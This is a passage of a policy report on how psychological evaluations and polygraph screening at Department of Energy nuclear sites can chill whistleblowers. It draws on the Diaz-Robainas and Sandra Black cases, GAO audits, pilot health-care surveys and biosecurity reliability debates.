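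On July 30 Hosmer ordered Diaz-Robainas to see a psychologist the next day. He got the appointment postponed and then missed it, and Hosmer took away his access badge. When Diaz-Robainas refused to attend a rescheduled appointment on August 19, Hosmer fired him.

Diaz-Robainas complained under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. In 1993 a Labor Department judge recommended dismissing the case, reasoning that an order to see a psychologist was not a punishment and that the company had not known of any protected activity when it gave the order. The Secretary of Labor rejected both points in January 1996, finding that the order could be an adverse action because Florida Power & Light's policy left the decision to managers, and that Hosmer had known about the safety complaints since February.

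The Secretary found that Hosmer had ordered the evaluation solely to discourage Diaz-Robainas from going to the press or the NRC. Earlier that year, Hosmer had told Diaz-Robainas to stop putting his complaints in letters. Hosmer had observed him only twice that year. He did not consult the company ombudsman who had been meeting with Diaz-Robainas, or Pagnozzi, who saw the engineer almost daily, had training in spotting psychological problems and had never doubted his fitness. When the engineer's lawyer asked for a reason, Hosmer said he feared sabotage, an explanation the company later backed away from.

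The Secretary accepted that Diaz-Robainas had mishandled several projects and that FP&L had valid reasons for its July appraisal of his work. Diaz-Robainas had also told managers he was under stress, which can be a proper reason for a referral. But the Secretary concluded that Hosmer had used the stress as an excuse, because Hosmer had known about it for months and acted only after the threat to call a newspaper.

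The Secretary wrote that attending the evaluation and then filing a complaint might have been more prudent than refusing to go, and that FP&L would have won if Diaz-Robainas had failed to prove retaliation. Because he did prove it, the Secretary ordered FP&L to offer him his job back with back pay.

### The regulator's response

The NRC adopted the Secretary's finding that July and proposed a $100,000 fine, the legal maximum for a single violation. FP&L still maintained that it had referred Diaz-Robainas because his performance had declined and his behavior had changed. It also warned that the decision would make managers reluctant to question anyone's fitness. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, the NRC replied that operators must watch for worrying changes in behavior but may not use that duty to retaliate.

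FP&L's warning is worth taking seriously, because a manager who hesitates to deal with an unstable reactor operator could cause real harm. But Hosmer could have avoided most of the evidence against him by asking Diaz-Robainas's colleagues whether they were worried. A manager with an honest concern would probably want to ask them anyway.

FP&L appealed to a federal court, and the NRC let it delay payment until the appeal ended. The parties then settled, and the Labor Department approved the settlement in November 1996, according to the department's *Whistleblower Decisions*. It is unclear whether FP&L ever paid the fine.

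In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening several of the rules for reactor workers (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). The proposal would reduce random drug testing for most employees and allow more saliva testing. It also covers access authorization, the rules that include behavioral observation. Its summary of major provisions does not mention any change to behavioral observation or to workers' appeals, which leaves unclear whether either would change. The NRC took comments until July 27.

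### How HRP compares

| | Who can order an evaluation | Reason required | Who can review a claim of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees | The agency, mainly in jobs with medical standards | Worrying behavior with no physical explanation, or a job standard that calls for the examination | Merit Systems Protection Board |
| Service members | A commander or supervisor | A good-faith belief that the person may need one | Inspector general |
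| Reactor workers, as in *Diaz-Robainas* | The plant operator, under its own policy | A question about fitness for duty | Department of Labor; the NRC can also fine the operator |
| HRP participants | The site's medical director or management, on top of the yearly evaluation | For the medical director, a concern to resolve; for management, none stated | OHA, for contractor employees who complain under Part 708 |

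Part 339 would do little for HRP participants even if it covered all of them, because it protects employees whose jobs lack medical standards, which HRP jobs have. The 1994 clause is more useful because it concerns motive, but it covers only federal employees. Most participants work for contractors and must rely on more general bans on reprisal.

*Diaz-Robainas* may directly help some workers in the Human Reliability Program. In October 1992 Congress extended the Energy Reorganization Act to many Department of Energy contractors, so an employee whose manager sends her to a psychologist after she reports a safety problem could cite the decision in a complaint to the Labor Department. The contractor would probably invoke *Egan*, especially if the Department of Energy had since revoked her certification.

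An HRP-certified worker who refused a psychiatric examination would be taking a bigger risk than Diaz-Robainas did, because officials can revoke her certification without a hearing if she fails to cooperate. She could still file a reprisal complaint, but her refusal would give the contractor a separate and simpler reason to remove her.

### When everyone is examined

The yearly HRP evaluation is harder to challenge than a referral because no manager has to order it. FP&L had compared its order to a rule that employees wear hard hats. The Secretary rejected the comparison because a hard-hat rule applies to everyone in the workplace, whereas Hosmer had picked out one engineer. The comparison does fit the yearly HRP interview, which every participant must undergo. A written notice of the kind the military once required would also be of little use, since every participant's notice would state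 the same reason.

Examining everyone helps a whistleblower because her appointment carries no particular stigma. A psychologist who has seen her before, or has seen her supervisor's earlier reports, can also compare a sudden complaint with that history, as Leslie Smith's psychologist could at Y-12.

A manager can misuse the yearly evaluation through what he tells the psychologist. In *Diaz-Robainas*, the psychologist had received only partial documentation, and he could remember only a long letter alleging discrimination and a memo protesting drug tests. The Secretary also cited a 1991 decision that treated a psychological evaluation as invalid because it relied on a background report that was itself proof of discrimination. That reasoning suits HRP better than rules about ordering examinations do. A reviewer could ask whether a supervisor's report changed after the employee made a disclosure,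 and whether other people who worked with her noticed the same problems. Hosmer's case failed partly because the direct supervisor disagreed with him. In HRP the direct supervisor usually writes the report, so a reviewer would need to hear from someone else.

A participant who keeps her certification may be unable to show that she suffered an adverse action. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes a 2001 ruling that a negative performance evaluation is not an adverse action unless it has tangible consequences for the job. In 2008 the department's review board adopted a test that sounds more generous, based on whether the employer's act could dissuade a reasonable worker from speaking up. It then held that a warning letter did not meet this test because the letter had not affected the worker's pay or led to discipline, and the employer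 had removed it from his file. An employer could make the same argument about a hostile HRP checklist that ended in recertification.

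## What surveys and audits show about fear of speaking up

Individual cases cannot show how many other employees kept quiet. GAO spent two years examining whether contractor employees at Department of Energy sites could raise concerns without fear, and published its review in July 2016.

GAO's auditors visited Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River, read 87 Part 708 case files from ten sites, and checked the methods of existing surveys by the department and its contractors. They did not conduct their own survey of workers, and their reported results do not separate HRP participants from other employees.

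The department had run many of those surveys because of trouble at Hanford. In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog, reported a "chilled atmosphere" at the site's waste treatment plant, and the department agreed to find out whether other sites had the same problem.

### What workers said

The most reliable figures come from surveys that outside experts ran at five sites in 2012 and 2013. The experts asked employees whether they agreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns". Sixty percent agreed at projects in Idaho and Savannah River, 65 percent at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, and 70 percent at a uranium project at Y-12. At Los Alamos, 65 to 78 percent agreed across three contractors. Between 62 and 92 percent of employees responded, depending on the site.

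At four of the five sites, 30 to 40 percent of respondents did not agree that managers rejected retaliation. Some of them may have had no opinion. The question also concerned managers' attitudes rather than employees' own behavior, and a worker who expects retaliation may still report a hazard. Pantex may be worse than average, because the department added it after hearing of alleged retaliation there.

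Contractors and department offices at twelve sites also assessed themselves using much weaker methods. The department's own reviewers found that people with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires. Some employees had to log in through a screen warning that the company might monitor their activity. One organization thought a 25 percent response rate was good. Several summaries left out or played down employees' comments about retaliation.

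In a separate survey at Savannah River, only 18 of 97 employees responded. Responses dropped within hours of the launch, after someone asked whether the shared folder holding the completed forms would protect people's anonymity. At Hanford in 2012, officials abandoned their first attempt at a survey when they discovered they could link answers to names. An employee who helped design the survey heard that some managers pressed staff for favorable answers on the second attempt. The consultant running it then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who wrote them.

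When few employees respond, a survey may understate fear of speaking up, because the most frightened employees have the most reason not to answer. It could instead overstate that fear if angry employees are the most likely to respond.

Hanford's waste plant contractor and the department's assessors judged similar survey results differently. The contractor was pleased when 63 to 74 percent of employees said they could raise concerns without fear. The assessors got 72 to 80 percent on a similar question in 2014 and marked the subject as "in need of attention". In 2015 they accidentally reversed the question's wording, which made the two years' results hard to compare.

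### Two penalties in twenty years

The department had issued two violation notices for retaliation in the previous twenty years, in 2005 and 2008, and one warning letter, in 2004. Both notices treated retaliation over nuclear safety as a safety violation in itself. In 2013 officials decided they had no authority to enforce that policy, because the department had never put it into a regulation.

Every department concerns manager GAO asked knew of contractors that had created a chilled work environment. Contracting officers could have penalized the companies but generally referred the problem back to them. One concerns manager said of his own program, "if I had a concern, I would not use it." He feared that telling his site's management about a serious complaint would expose the person who made it.

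GAO also reviewed a random sample of 30 complete Part 708 files. The employee did not appear to have a lawyer in 22 of them, while lawyers had written the contractor's response in 26. The department generally reimburses a contractor's legal costs unless the contractor loses. Because the department imposed few penalties, a contractor tempted to retaliate had little to fear from it, though this does not prove that retaliation was common.

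### Sandra Black at Savannah River

During the audit, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the contractor that manages the Savannah River Site, fired Sandra Black, whom GAO had interviewed. Black ran the company's employee concerns program. On October 27, 2014, she had told GAO that company lawyers and executives were interfering in her investigations.

Black later described four cases to the department's inspector general. In one, she said, the company's deputy general counsel told her and her assistant to reverse a finding that supported an employee's complaint of retaliation. In another, nuclear safety staff had said they would not report problems because they feared retaliation, and a vice president wrote a rebuttal that identified the staff. She also said that someone had complained about chemical storage and an executive had called that person a "rat".

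Three weeks after the GAO interview, Black's supervisor told her she was moving to a newly created job, which Black said had no staff or budget. Black protested to the company's president, Carol Johnson, who dropped the transfer but had the human resources office prepare termination papers on December 8. The company fired Black on January 7, 2015, for "unsatisfactory job performance". It had given her a $2,500 award in September 2014 for work beyond her normal level.

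The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712* (2017) reports no direct evidence of a retaliatory motive. But investigators considered the six weeks between the interview and the termination papers short enough to show that the interview had contributed to Black's firing. The company then had to meet the same standard of proof as Leslie Smith's employer. It offered only managers' recollections, given more than a year later, and no written criticism of Black's work.

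Johnson told the investigators that she had considered whether firing Black, the head of the concerns program, would have a chilling effect on employees. She concluded that the program would be "more effective" without Black.

The department ordered the company to rehire Black and pay her nearly $372,000, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The company said she would return to her old job that April but still denied firing her over the review. Black won through the inspector general's process under § 4712. An OHA investigator had dismissed her Part 708 complaint on procedural grounds because she had also complained to the Labor Department, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Decision and Order* on her appeal.

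Black's case is relevant because she ran the office where frightened employees were supposed to go. HRP played no part in her firing, and the investigators did not mention a psychological evaluation in their account.

### What the department changed

GAO made six recommendations. Three were still open nearly eight years later, when Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the department about them. GAO now lists one as open.

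| GAO's recommendation | The department's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Have an independent party regularly measure workers' willingness to raise concerns | Assessed contractors' survey methods and planned a report on the lessons for 2026 | Open, partly addressed |
| Make concerns programs more independent, and limit the return of complaints to contractors | Revised its order in 2019 and added a checklist on independence | Implemented |
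| Evaluate the § 4712 pilot program | Reviewed Part 708, but not which contractors had failed to adopt the pilot or why | Closed, not implemented |
| State in regulation that retaliation over nuclear safety is a safety violation | Amended its rules in January 2017 so that it can fine contractors | Implemented |
| Collect information on proven retaliation from other agencies and courts | Required quarterly reviews of Labor Department complaints and court decisions | Implemented |
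| Define a chilled work environment and how to hold contractors accountable for one | Revised its safety policy in 2018 | Implemented |

The third item became less important when Congress made the § 4712 protections permanent in December 2016. The last item is less settled than its status suggests. The revised policy refers to existing tools such as contract clauses and performance reviews, and GAO describes the steps as broadly defined. A contracting officer could still struggle to decide how much evidence is enough.

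The open recommendation matters most for measuring fear. The department has put much of its effort into checking contractors' surveys. The U.S. Department of Energy (2020) assessed how several sites monitored safety culture. GAO reports that such assessments found significant room for improvement in how sites wrote, ran and analyzed their surveys. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023) covers the company that fired Black, and a 2024 department assessment with the same title covers Sandia National Laboratories. Better questionnaires would help, but employees may still doubt the anonymity of a survey run by their employer.

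The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) praised Battelle Energy Alliance for using a repeated survey to track employees' perceptions at Idaho National Laboratory since 2011. The same company lost the Gonzales case, so a contractor can survey its workforce conscientiously and still treat an employee unlawfully.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) describes "extensive weaknesses" in how the department's sites involve workers in identifying problems. Workers may be afraid to speak up, but managers may also just fail to ask them. The office that carries out these assessments had significantly fewer federal staff that year.

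### Pilots who avoid doctors

There is better data on a related problem in aviation, where pilots may stay silent about their health. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and they must tell an examiner about illnesses and medication that could disqualify them. HRP participants face a similar choice because they must report their own treatment.

William Hoffman, a neurologist and aeromedical researcher, and six other physicians surveyed US pilots online between November 2019 and August 2021. Of the 3,765 pilots in the results, 56.1 percent had at some time avoided health care, mainly because they feared losing their certificate. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the pilots' union ALPA, reports that 26.8 percent in the same survey had misrepresented or withheld information for similar reasons. Seven percent had failed to disclose a prescription medication,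 according to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*.

These figures do not show how common this is among all pilots. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance about medical certification may have been more likely to take part. ALPA cautioned that the sample did not specifically reflect airline pilots. A pilot who put off one appointment twenty years ago could also count as having avoided care.

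*Healthcare related aversion and care seeking patterns of female aviators* (2021) reports an anonymous online survey in which 83.7 percent of 154 female pilots had experienced aversion to health care, compared with 27.5 percent of 131 women who did not fly. The comparison is useful because many people who aren't pilots also avoid doctors. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without pilots' need for a medical certificate.

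Military pilots are probably closer to HRP participants, since they too work for the national security system. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* draws on the 264 military pilots in Hoffman's survey. Seventy-two percent had avoided care, 42.5 percent had withheld information at a medical screening, and about a third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed evaluation. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that nobody could verify the anonymous answers. Because these pilots were part of Hoffman's survey, their answers do not independently confirm its findings.

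Patel, Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 1,405 Canadian pilots in *Health Care Avoidance Among Canadian Pilots*. The *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* found a slightly lower rate of avoidance among them than among the American pilots, but it too relied on volunteers. Strand, Lystrup and Martinussen (2022), in *Under-reporting of self-reported medical conditions in aviation*, concluded that under-reporting could be significant and that its true extent needed more study.

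*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 French airline pilots, found that 28.3 percent did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. Protecting their careers might change some pilots' behavior, since 54 percent said they were willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. But the procedure was hypothetical, so pilots might not act as they said, and nearly half did not say they were willing.

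*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of earlier research, describes stigma and overconfidence as reasons for silence, along with fear for one's job. Pilots tend to be more confident in their own mental health than in their colleagues', and someone who wrongly believes he is well won't see a problem to report, even if reporting is safe.

### Hiding an illness and hiding a hazard

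The surveys of pilots support a fairly narrow conclusion about HRP, that some participants probably avoid treatment or conceal it because a diagnosis could end their work. Even that is an inference from another occupation. A similar survey of troops in the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's counterpart to HRP for people who work with nuclear weapons, would be a closer comparison.

It is a bigger step to conclude that HRP participants also keep quiet about hazards. A pilot who admits to depression gives the examiner a direct reason to ground him, but reporting a broken alarm does not cast doubt on a technician's health. She is at risk only if a supervisor resents the report and uses the evaluation against her. She may also have a strong reason to speak up, since the hazard could injure her.

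But reluctance to report counseling could also discourage workers from raising safety concerns. A technician might drop a dispute over a hazard to avoid needing counseling that she would have to report. The pilot surveys contain no evidence on whether this happens.

### Why counting complaints is not enough

Fear is hard to judge from the number of safety complaints, because employees can react to intimidation in opposite ways. GAO's auditors learned of two contractors where this happened. One used a freedom-of-information request to obtain records of an employee's dealings with the department's concerns office, then warned its staff at a meeting not to use that office. Complaints from its employees fell substantially.

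At another site, almost certainly Savannah River, complaints to the department rose after the contractor fired its concerns manager. Employees said they no longer trusted the contractor's program, and one asked, "what do you think they will do to me?" Fear had increased the number of complaints made to the department, presumably while reducing the number made to the contractor.

Researchers would therefore need to count reports through every channel, including supervisors, both concerns offices and the inspector general. They should also record how many people gave their names, because a shift from named to anonymous reports could be a sign of fear even if the total stayed the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission watches for both proven and unproven allegations of retaliation because its officials believe both discourage workers from speaking up.

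### A study that could isolate HRP

The most direct test would follow jobs as sites bring them into HRP and compare them with similar jobs that stay outside. Suppose that reports in the new HRP jobs fall from 12 to 8 a year per 100 workers, while reports in the comparison jobs fall from 12 to 11. The estimated effect of HRP is the difference between the two changes:

(8 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −3 reports per 100 workers a year

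This comparison subtracts the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a new site manager. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so researchers should check that the groups' reporting rates moved together in the years before the change. They should also follow the same workers throughout, because people who dislike being monitored may transfer out when their jobs enter the program.

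A site may bring a job into HRP because the work has become more dangerous. The added hazards would then produce more reports, which could hide a chilling effect. HRP's yearly training could also raise the number of reports by teaching people to report. One remedy is to take the hazards that inspectors find independently and measure what share workers had already reported. If that share falls after a job enters HRP, a drop in the number of hazards cannot explain it.

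The program is so small that an effect would be hard to detect. If a site brought 200 jobs into HRP, 12 reports per 100 workers would mean 24 a year, and chance alone would typically move that figure up or down by about five. The effect in the example would be only six reports, so researchers would have to combine several sites and years, and include minor reports as well as formal complaints.

Researchers could separate the effect of the supervisor's review from that of HRP's other parts by using differences in employees' certification dates. If employees fear the review, they should raise fewer concerns with that supervisor in the weeks before it is due and more in the weeks after. Each employee would serve as her own comparison. This method would miss anyone who stays quiet all year, but it would not require any job to enter or leave the program.

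A survey could then ask about concerns that never appear in any count. Since employees distrust promises of anonymity, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the participants, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have held back a safety concern because of my HRP review". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20 percent have held back a concern for that reason, and in most cases nobody can tell which ones. The method needs a large sample because answers to the harmless statements add random variation.

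Contractors could also check whether the safety data they already collect agree with the results of such a survey. EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, describes in a guide to safety indicators how one company compared more than a decade of internal data with an independent survey. Few other contractors have an outside survey to use, which is another reason to carry out GAO's remaining recommendation.

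## Screening scientists: polygraphs at the weapons laboratories and reliability checks for biologists

In 1999 the Department of Energy began giving lie detector tests to scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and after seven years of argument it dropped most of the tests. In 2009 a federal advisory board considered a national reliability program for biologists who work with dangerous pathogens and decided against it. Researchers resemble the staff of AI companies more than guards and machine operators do, because they are used to criticizing methods openly and many can find work elsewhere.

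### From 800 employees to 20,000

In 1998 US officials obtained intelligence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for unlawfully keeping national security information. Stroh (2000), in *Are polygraph tests lying to us?*, reported that Lee passed the Energy Department's polygraph test, but that an FBI expert later concluded from the same results that he had lied.

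Until then the department had used polygraphs only to investigate particular incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began screening about 800 people in high-risk programs in March 1999, and in August it proposed to test 3,000. That fall Congress raised the number to 13,000, including everyone in the Personnel Security Assurance Program, one of the two programs that later became HRP. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied that 800 would be enough, but Congress extended the requirement again the next year. By 2003 more than 20,000 people could have faced a test.

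The polygraph examiner strapped tubes around the employee's chest and abdomen, put plates on two fingers and a blood pressure cuff on one arm, and asked for yes or no answers. The questions covered six subjects, including espionage, sabotage and unauthorized contact with foreigners. A typical question was "Have you disclosed classified information to any unauthorized person?" If the employee reacted strongly, the examiner could order more tests or refer the case for investigation.

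A broad polygraph question about unauthorized disclosure can trouble an honest person. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review that the Department of Energy commissioned, noted that people may believe they are lying when their answers are true. An employee who had lawfully described a classified hazard to an inspector general could truthfully answer no to the question, but she might still be nervous.

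### The objections at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, produced an early and detailed criticism of the program. Its president, C. Paul Robinson, admitted he did not know what position management should take and asked his senior scientists for advice. A group of them answered in *Polygraphs and Security* (1999) that polygraph tests had no adequate scientific basis.

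According to the theory behind the polygraph, the machine registers a liar's fear of getting caught. It therefore works best on people who believe in it, and the group doubted that employees with graduate degrees in physics would. The group also gave an example in which 1 percent of 5,000 employees are subversives and the test is right 90 percent of the time. The test would flag 45 of the 50 subversives and 495 of the 4,950 innocent employees, so 91.7 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

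The department expected only about 2 percent of employees to fail. The group pointed out that examiners could keep the number that low only by letting more subversives pass. The group also predicted that testing would drive away talented staff and discourage recruits.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Three years later the National Research Council reached much the same conclusion with better evidence. Its committee drew on 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In those studies, polygraph tests distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee thought they would almost certainly be less accurate in screening, where the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

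The committee illustrated screening with an imagined workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and said that no real polygraph was likely to be that accurate in the field. Someone must also decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, so the table gives the committee's results for a strict threshold and a lenient one. The last row is calculated from the committee's figures.

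| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

At the strict threshold, the test fails 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of the loyal employees. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is the number of spies who fail divided by everyone who fails:

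8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

The test is right about most people, but loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false accusations than correct ones. The rarity of spies matters more than the quality of the test. If the police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones would fail, so a suspect who failed would have an 83 percent chance of being guilty.

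At the lenient threshold, nearly all the loyal employees pass and the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing therefore lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing cleared a person of suspicion, and warned that they might relax other precautions as a result.

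Critics sometimes cited figures for the strict threshold, although the department appeared to use the lenient one. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said that testing 20,000 people would put about 3,000 innocent employees under further review, a number that follows from the strict threshold. On the committee's figures for the lenient threshold, about 80 innocent employees would have failed, and the greater danger would have been the spies who passed.

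### What applies to a psychologist's evaluation

The committee wrote that its conclusions hold for any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for the HRP psychological evaluation, so the 80 and 16 percent figures may not apply to it. But if the evaluation is meant to find the rare participant who would steal plutonium or sabotage a weapon, nearly everyone the psychologist flags will be harmless unless the evaluation is far more accurate than a polygraph.

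HRP psychologists also look for much more common problems. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 participants drink enough to impair their work, and that an interview is as accurate as the strict polygraph in the committee's example. The psychologist would correctly flag 400 people and wrongly flag 1,520. About one in five of those flagged would have the problem, compared with one in 200 in the committee's example.

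Doctors can check for a drinking problem with a laboratory test or a second opinion. The committee observed that medical screening usually relies on a more accurate follow-up test like these, and that the polygraph has none. There is also no such test for a psychologist's suspicion that someone might betray a secret.

The committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. HRP is stricter because officials take a person off the job before they look into the concern. They also resolve doubt in favor of security, so they in effect choose the strict threshold.

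Reprisal is also harder to detect when most of the people flagged are harmless. Even an honest psychologist would wrongly flag many people, so a mistaken judgment about a whistleblower says little about anyone's motive. A manager who wanted to harm a critic could pass off a deliberate flag as one of these mistakes.

The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph as liars do if others believe they are guilty. Similarly, someone who has been fighting with her managers for months might seem unstable in an interview, though no polygraph study can show how often that happens.

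### The defense of screening, and the retreat

Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, defended screening at the 2003 hearing while conceding much of the criticism. He said that screening at other agencies had led employees to admit passing classified information to foreign intelligence services, and had stopped some clandestine relationships before they began. He compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip, which may be false or malicious but which investigators still follow up. The comparison is good if officials actually treat the result as a tip. His evidence is harder to weigh, because he drew partly on classified summaries and did not say how many innocent people the same tests had put under suspicion.

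The National Research Council's committee agreed that polygraph screening could deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, but attributed those effects to people's belief in the machine. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy they think is real. If the effects do depend on belief, the weapons laboratories were among the worst places to use polygraphs. An expert panel that visited the laboratories for the House Intelligence Committee in 2000 considered the polygraph essential to counterintelligence, but found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to it.

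In April 2003, the department proposed keeping its polygraph program unchanged. By September, McSlarrow was recommending mandatory tests for about 4,500 people and random tests for a small share of another 6,000. He also wanted to no longer test everyone in the two programs about to merge into HRP, because many of those employees handled nuclear materials without regular access to the most sensitive secrets.

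The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and ended polygraph screening without a specific cause, except for some random tests. The remaining causes include signs of unreported foreign contacts and assignments for which another agency requires a test. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people under the new rule, and its policy was not to base access decisions on a polygraph result alone. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a longtime critic, credited the department with listening to its employees and the public, according to Nextgov's *DOE reduces use of polygraph technology* (2006). The regulations, Part 709, were still in force in August 2026.

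### Alan Zelicoff and the op-ed

Alan Zelicoff, a physician and senior scientist at Sandia who opposed the tests, said that the laboratory forced him out. He told reporters in 2000 that polygraphs made the staff feel like "widgets" (Government Executive, *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests*, 2000). In April 2003 he told the Associated Press (2003) that false positives had ruined some scientists' careers. On May 27 he published an article in *The Washington Post* titled "Polygraphs: Worse Than Worthless".

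In *The Polygraph vs. National Security*, Zelicoff wrote that his supervisor suspended him without pay within days for "insubordination". When he returned, she barred him from working on disease-tracking software he had spent four years developing. He told colleagues at the state health department that the ban was retaliation, and a week later she suspended him again. He appealed to Sandia's president, got no reply and resigned that July.

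Sandia denied that Zelicoff's departure had anything to do with his public statements. In internal memos, it said he had not followed the procedures for speaking publicly about national security, and also mentioned an alleged security infraction. Zelicoff called the charges groundless.

The first suspension came soon after the article, which supports Zelicoff's account. But a weapons laboratory has good reason to review what its staff publish. To tell whether managers used the review rule as a pretext, an investigator would need to know how they treated scientists who broke it without embarrassing the department. No official finding appears to settle the matter. Zelicoff was also a partisan witness. He wrote that the National Research Council saw no chance of a polygraph ever catching a spy, but the strict test in the council's worked example catches eight.

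By his own account, then, Zelicoff lost his position through ordinary discipline, not a failed polygraph. Colleagues who had contacted him about their tests told him that examiners had asked about their medical histories, accused them of lying and kept them for as long as four hours. He wrote that none of them dared to appeal because they feared for their jobs. One, who had worked at Sandia for 26 years, asked, "what reason is there in complaining?" That sounds more like resignation than fear, but resignation also keeps people from complaining. These are secondhand reports that a critic selected, so they show that some employees kept quiet but not how many.

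The scientists did much better when they objected as a group. Sandia's management had asked for the 1999 review, although Zelicoff says the department ignored the result. Congress then told the department to take the National Research Council's findings into account, and both New Mexico senators pressed it to change course. It helped that the scientists were disputing a general policy and that outsiders could check the evidence in published research. A technician who reports a fault in a classified process usually has neither advantage.

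### Did scientists leave?

The evidence that polygraphs drove scientists away is thin. Ian Hoffman wrote in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (2000) that several scientists had abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos the previous year. Aftergood claimed in a *Science* essay, *Polygraph Testing and the DOE National Laboratories* (2000), that because of the policy the laboratories had lost some of the country's most gifted scientists and found it harder to recruit young researchers, as Stroh reported.

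Scientists had other reasons to be unhappy besides the polygraph policy. In 2000 two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared at Los Alamos and later turned up. In *Science and Security*, their inquiry into the episode, Baker and Hamilton described its "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of the laboratory. A scientist who left that year might have been tired of the polygraph, the investigation or the angry speeches in Congress.

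In 2002, a commission on security at the department's laboratories, chaired by the former defense official John Hamre, reported that polygraph screening had caused "severe morale problems". The National Research Council mentioned the loss of skilled staff only as a possibility. The commission's finding is better evidence than a forecast, though unhappy people often stay in their jobs. Nobody appears to have compared resignations or rejected job offers for jobs that required the test with those for similar jobs that did not.

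### Biologists and the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

If the FBI was right, the attacker already had permission to work with anthrax. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to improve the reliability of people with access to anthrax and other "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. The minutes of the board's April 2009 meeting (NSABB, 2009) describe the task as balancing security against continued progress in the life sciences.

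The slides for the board's draft report, NSABB (2009), warned that weak security could leave the country exposed, but that an overly burdensome program could be a "powerful disincentive" to responsible researchers. The board saw losing researchers as a security risk too, because it considered a thriving research community the best defense against both natural outbreaks and bioterrorism. Its concern about losing them was a prediction, since no national program existed yet.

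NSABB's final report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), did not recommend a formal national reliability program. The board found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and have institutions build a culture of shared responsibility in which colleagues report worrying behavior.

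A two-person rule, under which nobody works with a pathogen alone, would not require predicting a scientist's behavior. But NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* records a general lack of support for such a rule. The rule would have required laboratories to find a second qualified person for work that one person can do.

A separate committee reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It noted that the people accused or convicted in several major terrorism and espionage cases had passed their screening, which is a reason to pay attention to what happens after hiring. It recommended a laboratory culture of trust and responsibility. Colleagues are more likely to mention a worrying change early if they expect the person to get help. Without that trust, they may keep quiet to protect a friend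 or use a report to settle a grudge. HRP requires reporting, which may overcome loyalty to a friend but does not stop people from filing reports out of spite.

### The case for checking the records

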